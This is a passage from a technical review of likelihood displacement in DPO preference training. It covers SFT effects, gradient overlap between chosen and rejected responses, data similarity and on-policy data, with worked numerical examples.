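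For on-policy data, then, a joint fall is less surprising than for pairs that other models wrote. The two kinds of data also start from very different places. Shen and colleagues measured both with Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Source of the responses | Chosen | Rejected | Similarity of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, written by other models | -361.5 | -461.1 | 0.64 |
| Written by the model itself | -107.8 | -110.4 | 0.86 |

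The model gave a typical token in its own responses a probability of about 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. Among the responses it generated, the chosen and rejected ones were also almost equally probable before training.

In iterative runs, the reference model changes with every round, so the logged implicit rewards start again from zero each time. A chosen reward of -1 in round one and another of -1 in round two refer to different responses and different reference models, so they can't be added to get the total fall for any response. To follow the fall across rounds, developers would have to keep a fixed set of pairs and score it with every new model.

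### Video and image models

Xu and colleagues report likelihood displacement in diffusion models that generate video. A diffusion model makes an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a video is a sum over all the possible paths from noise to that video. This sum can't be computed, as *Linear-DPO* (2026) explains for images, so the exact log-probability that DPO needs isn't available.

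Developers use the model's prediction error instead. They add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image or video, which gives $x_t$, and ask the model to predict the noise from $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the prompt $c$. The DPO log-ratio then becomes, up to a weight that depends on the noise level,

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

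This substitute is positive if the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model. *TeleBoost* (2026) describes the same kind of substitute for video, so in practice a fall in the chosen video's probability means a larger prediction error on that video.

In video models too, the loss can fall while the model gets worse at reproducing both videos in a pair. For example, if the error on both videos is 0.10 before training, and afterwards it is 0.11 on the chosen video and 0.15 on the rejected one, the margin has grown even though both errors have risen. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports the same pattern in image models, where pushing too hard against the rejected image can also raise the error on the preferred one.

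Xu and colleagues trace the problem in video models to two situations. When the reward margin between the chosen and rejected videos is small, the updates for the two videos conflict. When the margin is large, training doesn't raise the chosen video's likelihood as far as it could. The denoising errors used for video models aren't measured in nats and depend on how developers weight the noise levels, so a fall in a video model can't be measured on the same scale as one in a language model.

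### A few tokens carry much of the change

A fall of 45 nats in a response's log-probability could mean that every token has become slightly less likely, or that a few tokens have become nearly impossible. To find out which, Im and colleagues trained three models with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with betas between 0.01 and 0.03, and compared each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model.

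In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction. But the token that lost the most in each response typically lost about 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues give counts for the other two models. The shares of the net change and the averages for the remaining tokens can be calculated from their figures.

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | OLMo 7B |
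|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Average change per token, in nats | -0.30 | -0.16 |
| Tokens that lost more than 2 nats | 2,880 (4.9%) | 1,016 (1.8%) |
| Average change of those tokens | -4.1 | -5.9 |
| Their share of the net change | 68% | 68% |
| Average change of all other tokens | -0.10 | -0.05 |
| Largest loss by a single token | -22.6 | -57.4 |

At these averages, a 200-token response would lose about 59 nats in Mistral and 32 in OLMo. Without the outliers, a typical token would be only 5 to 10% less likely than before. One token in OLMo lost 57 nats, more than the average chosen response lost in total in the Zephyr-7B-beta log.

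The 68% is a share of the *net* change, which overstates the concentration because many tokens gained probability and offset part of the drops. If three tokens change by -4, -2 and +2 nats, the net change is -4, so the first token's drop equals the whole net change but is only two thirds of the total drop. Im and colleagues also don't specify whether these tokens come from chosen responses, rejected responses or both. If rejected responses are included, some of the largest drops are probably an intended effect of DPO.

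Many of the outlier tokens have little to do with the content of a response. In OLMo, line breaks make up nearly a fifth of them, and the marker that ends a response appears 37 times. In Mistral, function words such as "the" and "and" make up 19% and punctuation 12%. Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely. A response can become millions of times less probable because a different line break is now more likely in two places.

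Im and colleagues argue that a few tokens move so far because the gradient of a token's log-probability is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, and dividing by a very small probability makes rare tokens dominate the update. Rare tokens do get larger updates, but the effect is limited because $\nabla \pi$ shrinks along with $\pi$. In a model with a softmax output, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the token's own score is $1 - \pi$, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. The gradient on a rare token's score is therefore about a hundred times that on a near-certain token's score, and in a rejected response it grows slightly as the token becomes rarer. It shrinks only when the margin of the whole pair is large enough to flatten the loss.

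## How supervised fine-tuning before DPO affects the fall

Developers usually run SFT before DPO, and in 2024 some researchers suspected that this step causes the chosen log-probability to fall. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses lost probability when SFT came first, but not when SFT was skipped. Their mathematical argument that developers should expect a fall after SFT is sound, but it requires a condition that few DPO runs meet. In other runs, chosen responses lost probability without SFT and gained it after SFT.

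### Runs with and without SFT

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, using the default settings of the original DPO code. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. When they started DPO directly from the pretrained model, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen reward stayed above zero.

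They also tried contrastive preference learning, a related method for preferences between sequences of actions, on a robot bin-picking dataset. The implicit rewards again fell after SFT and rose without it, so the pattern isn't limited to text. Similarly, in Pang and colleagues' runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chosen log-probability declined more steeply after SFT on the chosen answers.

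Rafailov and colleagues plot their curves but don't state the size of the changes. The TL;DR comparison also covers only one model and one dataset, so the case for a general rule rests mostly on their mathematical argument.

### The argument for expecting a fall

The argument uses the KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

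Multiplying the identity given earlier for on-policy data by beta shows that the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so this average is negative once the trained model differs from the reference. This doesn't depend on the DPO loss, and would be equally true if the model's weights had been changed at random.

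The original DPO paper recommends making the reference model by running SFT on the chosen responses. If that model reproduces their distribution exactly, the chosen responses count as samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward must then fall below zero as soon as DPO changes the model's distribution over responses.

The first premise alone doesn't show that the chosen response loses probability. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After DPO, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A has gained 0.59 nats and B has lost 1.61, so the average change over samples from the reference is

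$$0.5 \times 0.59 - 0.5 \times 1.61 = -0.51$$

The average has fallen, as it must. But if A is the chosen response, DPO has made it much more likely, as the developers wanted.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and use SFT on the chosen responses to close it. Some later summaries leave out the condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), for instance, reports their conclusion as DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response". The case of A and B is a counterexample to that version of the conclusion.

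### When chosen responses can still gain probability

In a real dataset, the chosen response to similar prompts varies, so the result depends on how often A and B are each chosen. The table changes only the data and keeps the same reference model (0.5 and 0.5) and trained model (0.9 and 0.1).

| Share of chosen responses that are A | How this could come about | Average change in chosen log-probability |
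|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every pair has A as chosen and B as rejected | +0.59 |
| 90% | Raters sometimes prefer B | +0.37 |
| 75% | Developers sample two responses from the reference, and raters pick A whenever they differ | +0.04 |
| 50% | The reference model matches the distribution of chosen responses | -0.51 |

The second premise holds only in the last row. With these two models, the chosen responses gain probability on average whenever more than about 73% of them are A.

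The same reasoning works for any number of responses. If $p$ is the distribution that the chosen responses come from, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the reference model is from the distribution of chosen responses, and the second measures how far the trained model is from it. Chosen responses therefore gain probability if DPO brings the model closer to that distribution and lose probability if DPO moves the model further away. They can gain at most the first term, so if SFT has already reduced that term to zero, they can only lose probability.

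In the 90% row, the trained model matches the chosen responses exactly, so 0.37 is the largest possible gain. If DPO then pushed the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the gain would shrink to 0.22, and at 0.9999 and 0.0001 it would become a loss of 0.23. The DPO loss can keep falling as the gap widens, even after the model has passed the point where it best fits the chosen responses.

### How closely SFT matches the chosen responses

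Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) question the second premise in a footnote to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. (Rafailov is an author of both papers.) They point out that the premise requires the reference model to match the distribution of chosen responses exactly, which it doesn't in typical pipelines because both responses in a pair come from that model. The chosen responses are then the better-rated part of its output, as in the 75% row. Even if developers run SFT on the chosen responses alone, Tajwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether the model would reproduce the distribution of those responses.

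Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably leaves the chosen responses in the training data plenty of room to gain probability during DPO, at least through memorization. Most preference datasets have one chosen response per prompt, so a model that matched the data exactly would give that response a probability of 1, or a log-probability of 0. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes one or two epochs of SFT as typical before preference training, which is too little to bring a response of several hundred tokens close to that probability.

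The argument is more plausible for held-out pairs. For these, the model has to match the wider distribution from which people or models produced the chosen responses, and it can do so while giving each response a tiny probability. If SFT came close to matching that distribution, the probability of new chosen responses would have little room to rise. But nobody can directly measure how close SFT came, because that would require knowing the probability of each response under the process that produced it.

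Two runs on UltraFeedback show that an SFT stage does not by itself determine whether the probability of chosen responses falls. The SFT data for Zephyr-7B-beta were GPT-3.5 dialogues, not the chosen responses from its preference pairs, so the second premise gives no reason to expect a fall. The log-probability of the held-out chosen responses still fell by 45 nats. Tajwar and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model with the same kind of SFT, and the probability of the chosen responses rose. They attribute the fall to several causes, including the amount of data, the similarity of the two responses and the capacity of the model.

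### Runs without SFT

In the one-prompt, one-token experiment by Razin and colleagues, the chosen token also lost probability in base models, which have had pretraining but no SFT. The largest drop was bigger after SFT in four of the six cases and smaller in the other two.

These drops are again measured from a peak, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' argument is about the difference between the trained model and the reference. The appendix to Razin and colleagues' paper also lists the tokens that gained most from the start of training, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the average gain in the chosen token's probability. If the token was among the top three gainers in only some of the runs, the number of those runs is in brackets.

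| Model | Chosen over rejected | Base model, 5 steps | Base model, 25 steps | Base model, 100 steps | After SFT, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | +0.98 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.18 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.86 | +0.02 (1 of 8) |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | +0.89 (7 of 9) | +0.89 | +0.46 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | +0.29 (8 of 10) | +0.94 | +0.95 | +0.84 |
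| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.12 (5 of 7) | not in the top three |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | +0.88 | not in the top three | +0.99 | +0.86 |

In five of the six base-model cases, the chosen token was clearly more probable after 100 steps than at the start. The sixth, "Yes" in Llama 3 8B, had a small gain in at least five of its seven runs. In the most extreme drop in the experiment, the probability of "Sure" in Llama 3 8B fell from 0.99 to almost zero, and by step 25 most of it had gone to " certain", with a leading space. By step 100 "Sure" had recovered completely.

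These runs show that a chosen token can lose most of its probability without SFT, and Razin and colleagues present them as evidence against SFT as the cause. But on average the runs don't show likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. They are consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' result on TL;DR, where the chosen reward stayed above zero without SFT. A base model initially gives a one-word answer such as "Yes" very little probability (at most 0.02 in OLMo 1B), so almost any training that favours the word leaves its probability higher than it started.

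A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of a net fall. Razin and colleagues used the same three models with whole responses from UltraFeedback, and describe one epoch of DPO without SFT first. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell on some subsets of the data and rose on others. Since each comparison used the same models, the difference came from the choice of preference pairs.

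Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared DPO alone with SFT followed by DPO in models that write code. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,500 preference pairs from two tasks. The preferred program was more correct in one task and more efficient in the other. SFT used the chosen programs from these pairs. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

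In Yin and colleagues' experiment, SFT alone raised the log-probability of the chosen responses throughout. DPO lowered it, whether or not SFT came first. DPO alone also lowered the log-probability of every other kind of response they tracked, except the model's own most confident output. They don't specify whether they started from base models or from the instruction-tuned versions, which have already been through SFT, so the DPO-only run may not be a test of DPO without SFT. Still, adding SFT on the chosen responses didn't cause the fall, since the fall also happened without that step.

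### More or less SFT

If SFT limits how much the chosen responses can gain, a longer SFT stage should leave less room for a rise. One could test this by saving a model after zero, one, three and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, running the same DPO from each copy, and comparing how the chosen log-probabilities change on held-out pairs. No published study appears to have done this and reported the chosen log-probabilities, although several come close.

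*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with ten epochs of SFT and then DPO. During DPO, its confidence in most responses decayed much faster than that of a model that continued SFT at the same learning rate. This comparison is between DPO and more SFT, so it doesn't show whether ten epochs of SFT before DPO led to a larger fall than one epoch would have.

The same work attributes the fall to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable rejected response shifts probability from nearly all other responses to the model's most likely output. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is less probable beforehand. On this account, SFT would worsen the later fall if it made the rejected responses less probable, but it doesn't always do so. Tajwar and colleagues found that training only on chosen responses also raised the probability of the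 rejected ones, presumably because the two have so much in common.

Other studies vary the SFT stage and measure the quality of the final model. *From SFT to RL* finds that models trained to detect security vulnerabilities in code perform better after DPO if they have had more epochs of SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that using a smaller learning rate during SFT improves performance on instruction-following tasks after DPO. These results don't show whether the chosen responses gained or lost probability, because a model can improve on a benchmark in either case.

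SFT on the chosen responses is a good explanation for why they often fail to gain probability during DPO, because SFT has already provided much of the available gain. It doesn't explain how far their probability falls. With no room left for a rise, their log-probability could drop by 1 nat or 50, depending on how far DPO moves the model and in which direction.

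## How the outcome depends on the model and the preference data

A DPO update can raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, lower both, or raise both. The outcome depends on how much raising the probability of one response in a particular model also raises that of the other. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a condition for each outcome by approximating a single training step.

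### One training step

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. If $g^+$ is the gradient for the chosen response and $g^-$ the gradient for the rejected one, a DPO step on one pair changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,c\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

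Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c = \sigma(-\text{margin})$ is a positive weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin widens. The step follows the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response minus the direction that raises the probability of the rejected one.

For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This gives

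$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,c\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \!\cdot g^-\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,c\,\big(g^+ \!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The squared norm of the chosen gradient, $\|g^+\|^2$, measures how much the chosen response gains from the part of the step meant to make it more likely. The inner product $g^+ \cdot g^-$ measures how much it loses as a side effect of making the rejected response less likely. If the loss is larger than the gain, the chosen response becomes less likely.

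The table gives an invented example of each outcome. The factor $\eta\beta c$ is 0.1 in every example, which is far larger than in real training but keeps the numbers readable.

| Outcome | Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen, nats | Change in rejected, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | 6 | 6 | 5 | +0.1 | -0.1 |
| Both down | 4 | 9 | 5 | -0.1 | -0.4 |
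| Both up | 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The gap between the two responses grows in every row, so the loss falls. Subtracting the rejected change from the chosen one gives $\eta\beta c\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which can't be negative. A small step on one pair therefore can't lower the probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one.

The joint fall and the joint rise in the table could come from the same pair of responses with the labels swapped, as would happen if a rater changed their mind about which response was better.

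The angle between the gradients is also the same in all three rows, and only their lengths differ. Yuan and colleagues measured this angle while training two models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles, was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 in both models. At 0.85, the probability of the chosen response rises and that of the rejected one falls, as many people expect from DPO, only if the chosen gradient is between 0.85 and 1.18 times as long as the rejected one. If it is shorter than that, both probabilities fall, and if it is longer, both rise.

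Long responses tend to have large gradients because every token contributes, and unlikely tokens tend to contribute more than likely ones, although contributions from different tokens can cancel. A rejected response that is much longer than the chosen one, or much less likely under the model, is therefore a plausible cause of a fall in the probability of both responses.

The equations describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Developers usually train with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight, and average over batches of pairs. The gradients also change during training, so a preferred response whose probability rises at the first step may become less likely later. Still, the analysis applies beyond the DPO loss. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* shows that different preference losses share the same local update directions and differ only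 in the numbers that multiply them.

### Responses that share words

One-token answers are the easiest case to calculate. Yuan and colleagues consider a model that gives $M$ tokens equal probability and in which training changes only the final layer. When $M = 10$, the gradients of the chosen and rejected tokens' log-probabilities each have a squared norm of 0.9, and their inner product is -0.1, in units set by the model's internal state. Because the inner product is negative, lowering the rejected token's probability raises the chosen token's. The chosen token's log-probability rises by 1 unit and the rejected token's falls by 1.

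In the one-token experiment by Razin and colleagues, the chosen token often gained probability and then lost most of it. This is consistent with the calculation, which covers only the first step from an even start and keeps the earlier layers frozen. If training can change those layers too, the result also depends on the tokens' output vectors, which the model compares with its internal state to score each possible next token. Razin and colleagues show that training pushes the chosen token's probability down when its output vector is aligned with the rejected token's. The chosen token also loses probability to any other tokens whose vectors are aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors.

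Differences between the models' output vectors could help explain why "Yes" lost far more probability in Llama 3 8B than in Gemma 2B when both were trained to prefer it over "No".

Another effect occurs when longer responses share words after the point where they differ. Suppose the chosen response is "good film" and the rejected one is "bad film", and the model assigns equal probability to "good" and "bad". It gives "film" a probability of 0.8 after "good" and 0.6 after "bad". In both cases, one other word has the remaining probability.

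DPO doesn't directly reward a high probability for "film", but it can widen the gap between the two responses by making the word less likely in both. "Film" is less certain after "bad", so the gradient lowering its probability there is larger than the gradient raising it after "good". In a simplified model that Yuan and colleagues analyse, where each position in the response has its own adjustable scores, "film" loses 0.08 units in the chosen response and 0.16 in the rejected one, while "good" gains 1 unit. At these values, the chosen response would need 13 shared words like "film" before it lost more than it gained. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so the side effects can be much larger.

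Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model that they first trained with SFT on a sentiment task, by changing how the answers were phrased while keeping the task the same. The chosen log-probability rose only when the answers were single tokens. It fell when both answers ended in the same words, and fell further when that ending was longer. Some of the larger fall may reflect length, since a longer ending adds more terms to the summed log-probability. But length alone can't explain the change from a rise to a fall, which in this experiment came from the wording of the answers.

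### Different models on the same data

Yuan and colleagues also trained two models of similar size on the TL;DR pairs with the same settings: a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-6, batches of 16 pairs and one epoch. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of updating all the weights. They ran no SFT themselves, but both models were instruction-tuned and had already been through it.

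On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both rose in Mistral 7B Instruct and both fell in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The Llama curves stay between about -130 and -100 nats, so neither fell by more than about 30 nats. Since the data and settings were the same, the difference must come from the models. It can't be a simple effect of size, because the Llama model is only slightly larger.

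Under the one-step equations, the joint rise in Mistral suggests that its gradients were longer for chosen summaries than for rejected ones, and the joint fall in Llama 3 8B suggests the reverse. The Mistral result is less certain than the Llama result because a later passage in the same paper, next to a figure for Mistral, describes DPO as lowering both log-probabilities.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that in its UltraFeedback runs, the probability of preferred responses fell for Pythia 410M but rose slightly for LLaMA 7B, which also suggests that the model matters.

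### Runs that change the model and the data together

Tajwar and colleagues report a sharper contrast on held-out pairs. Training Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm lowered the log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses throughout, while training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback raised it for chosen responses and lowered it for rejected ones.

They think the data made the difference, given a large enough model. An UltraFeedback pair can contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, and models of different ability are likely to write quite different answers. The two responses in an AlpacaFarm pair were probably more alike because Pythia 1.4B wrote both, and a reward model then picked the better one. On this account, Mistral had enough capacity, and its examples were distinct enough, for it to learn to raise the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the other.

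The two runs fit that explanation but don't test it. Mistral has about five times as many parameters as Pythia 1.4B, it went through a different SFT stage, and other models had written its preference pairs. Any of these differences could have changed whether the probability of preferred responses rose or fell.

Both responses in each AlpacaFarm pair came from the reference model, which is itself a reason to expect the preferred response's probability to fall. By the KL argument, the probabilities of the two responses on new pairs cannot both rise on average, apart from sampling error. The argument sets no such limit for UltraFeedback.

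The two runs show that DPO can either raise or lower the probability of the chosen response. Someone who saw only one of them could have wrongly concluded that the probability always moves in the same direction.

#### The same recipe with the opposite result

Tajwar and colleagues describe their UltraFeedback run as having the same setup as Zephyr. Yet Zephyr-7B-beta's held-out chosen responses lost 45 nats.

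Some of the settings differ or may differ:

- **Batch size.** Tajwar and colleagues used 64 pairs per update. The Zephyr log implies about half as many, given roughly 64,000 prompts and 1,940 steps per epoch.
- **Beta.** Zephyr used 0.1. The other run used one of four values between 0.01 and 0.5.
- **Learning rate.** Tajwar and colleagues tried five values from 1e-7 to 1e-5. Their appendix lists the values they tried, but not the ones behind the published curves.
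- **Length of training.** Zephyr had three epochs, and nearly 90% of its fall came after the first.
- **Pairing.** Zephyr's developers picked the rejected response at random from the three lower-scoring ones. Another way of choosing it would give pairs with a different degree of overlap.

Training length, the most obvious explanation, can't easily account for the whole difference. In the Zephyr log, the gain never exceeds 0.4 nats, so stopping early would have produced a nearly flat curve instead of a clear rise. But the log covers few held-out pairs, so a different sample might have produced a slightly different curve.

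Neither run is enough to establish how the probability of preferred responses changes when Mistral 7B is trained on UltraFeedback. A model and a dataset with the same names can produce opposite curves depending on settings that many papers would report only in an appendix.

### Adding more pairs

To separate the effects of the data from those of the model, Tajwar and colleagues used an artificial task they could control completely. Each prompt was one token from a vocabulary of 100, and each response was a sequence of ten tokens. The model was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Mistral 7B. They sampled responses from the reference model, scored them with a known reward function, and trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, using the IPO loss instead of DPO.

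With few prompts, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. As the number of prompts grew, the chosen responses began to lose probability too. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data relative to the model's capacity. A small network can treat a few prompts separately, but it has to use the same weights for many prompts, so an update for one prompt also affects the responses to others.

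The task and the architecture stayed the same, so this tests the effect of data size better than the comparison between AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback does. However, each experiment used its own best of ten learning rates, so the learning rate may have changed along with the number of prompts. A network this small may also run out of capacity in ways that a model with billions of parameters doesn't.

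*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change with real text as the number of pairs grew. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained noticeably, while unrelated responses hardly changed. After one step on a whole dataset of pairs, many of the chosen responses lost probability.

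Averaging the loss over $n$ pairs shows how this can happen. The change in the chosen response of pair $i$ becomes

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) \approx \frac{\eta\,\beta}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j \; g_i^+ \!\cdot (g_j^+ - g_j^-)$$

The term with $j = i$ is the pair's own contribution, as in the one-step equation above. The other terms are side effects of training on other pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, a response's own pair contributes +0.40 to the sum, and each of the other 99 contributes -0.01. The total is -0.59, so the response's probability falls even though its own pair raises it and each of the other pairs has only a small effect.

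If the chosen responses in a dataset resemble one another, for instance in tone or format, a training step that raises the probability of one can also raise the probability of the others. Adding more pairs therefore doesn't always make the probability of chosen responses fall further. The effect depends on whether a typical chosen response has more in common with the other chosen responses or with the rejected ones.

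#### Responses that win some comparisons and lose others

Kim and colleagues also proved that if responses had no such influence on one another, a response would gain probability whenever it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. At the first step of DPO, every margin is zero, so the model predicts that each response wins half of its comparisons. A response that appears only once, as the chosen one, wins all of its comparisons, so under this assumption it must gain probability. The falls they observed on the full dataset therefore differ from what the theorem predicts, and they attribute them at least partly to similarity in meaning between responses.

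The experiment supports the idea that pairs interfere with one another. It is weaker evidence about the role of similarity of meaning, because going from one pair to many changes both the number of responses and how closely they are related. It also covers only one training step, so it doesn't show whether the affected responses would recover later.

The theorem suggests a simpler reason for some falls. If a dataset contains several responses to each prompt, the same response can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. This happens in the artificial task, where Tajwar and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt and paired each with every worse one, which gives 45 pairs per prompt if there are no ties. The sixth-best response is chosen in four of those pairs and rejected in five. It wins 44% of its comparisons, so by the theorem it should lose probability at the first step.

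The same goes for the seventh-, eighth- and ninth-best responses. Together with the sixth-best, they are the chosen response in 10 of the 45 pairs. Because all four are rejected more often than they are chosen, their probabilities would fall and pull down the average even in a run without any interference. This can't explain why adding prompts made the average worse, because the proportion of such pairs is the same for every prompt.

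### Selecting pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. They then took subsets of 512 pairs each from different parts of the ranking and trained the same model on each subset separately.

Training on the most similar pairs lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses, and training on the least similar pairs raised it. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of pairs can determine whether the log-probability rises or falls. It also counts against explanations based only on dataset size or model capacity.

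Razin and colleagues measure the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a language model reads a response, it produces a vector, called a hidden embedding, at each token. To calculate the score, they add up these vectors separately for each response, take the inner product of the two totals, and subtract the inner product of the chosen total with itself.

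This score has the same form as the one-step equation for the chosen response, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means that the chosen response overlaps more with the rejected one than with itself, which can happen only if the rejected response's embeddings sum to the longer vector. Embeddings take much less compute than gradients, so developers can score a whole dataset before training.

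The score also depends on length because it uses totals instead of averages. If every token had the same embedding, the score would be positive whenever the rejected response had more tokens than the preferred one and negative whenever it had fewer. The highest-ranked pairs may therefore include many with a long rejected response, as well as pairs that a human reader would call similar. This doesn't make the score a worse predictor, but it means that saying similar pairs cause the fall oversimplifies what the score measures.

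Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict whether the preferred response's probability would rise or fall. Neither did another similarity measure based on hidden embeddings. Edit distance can differ from similarity in the model's representations. A paraphrase can share few words with the original but have nearly the same representation, while adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and may change the representation a great deal. The failure of edit distance as a predictor limits how far the analysis in *Smaug* extends, since that analysis covers pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. A small edit distance can accompany a fall, as it did for the shared endings in GPT-2, but that doesn't make it a good way to rank the pairs in an ordinary dataset.

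Papers now often describe the pairs that cause the fall as hard to tell apart, but they don't all use the same test. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* calls a pair noisy if the reference model gives the two responses similar likelihoods. Two responses can be equally likely and have nothing else in common, such as a poem and a recipe that each have a log-probability of -200 nats. The CHES result doesn't show that training on such pairs would lower the probability of the preferred response.

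The score depends on both the preference pair and the model, because each model has its own embeddings. A dataset whose pairs are mostly distinct under one model could contain many similar pairs under another. This may explain why the TL;DR results differ between Mistral and Llama. It also means that developers can't label a preference dataset as safe or unsafe in this respect without naming the model they intend to train.

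#### Refusals

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in a more practical setting, where they trained chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench collection. They first sampled two responses to each prompt from the model being trained and preferred refusals over answers that complied. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses.

Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 74.4% of the prompts before DPO and 33.4% after it. If the two samples for each prompt are independent and the training prompts have a refusal rate similar to the initial one, at least 55% of the pairs would contain two refusals. In those pairs, DPO has to lower the probability of one refusal to favour another that is probably worded similarly.

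They also trained on what they call gold pairs, in which people had labelled the responses, and the chosen refusals gained probability. The similarity account predicts this, because a refusal and an answer that complies are very different texts. However, the gold pairs differed from the others both in who wrote the responses and in how distinct the responses were, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Removing pairs with a high similarity score also kept the refusal rate from collapsing. That result supports the similarity account more directly, since the remaining responses still came from the model itself.

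### Responses from the model itself and from other sources

The refusal runs seem to conflict with the common advice to use on-policy data. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue that the probabilities fall less when both responses come from the model being trained. They base this on an analysis of the loss and a small artificial model, and on performance tests of larger language models.

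The artificial model has four prompts and ten possible responses. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. In the on-policy version, each of the eight responses in the training pairs starts with a probability of 0.12. To imitate off-policy data, Yan and colleagues lower the starting probability to 0.02. In the on-policy version, the chosen responses gain probability at first but eventually lose some of it to the two unseen responses.

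They explain the difference by how quickly the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability is, in size, its slope with respect to the chosen probability multiplied by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one. When the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected probability. In their view, training then does little except suppress the rejected response, and the chosen response also becomes less likely because the two share tokens and patterns. A rejected response that starts at 0.12 takes longer to reach this stage than one that starts at 0.02.

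The ratio is correct only when change is measured in probability instead of log-probability. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so raising the chosen one by one nat has the same effect on the loss as lowering the rejected one by one nat, however rare the rejected response has become. The factor of 100 is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the chosen log-probability should fall. Whether it falls still depends on the overlap between the gradients.

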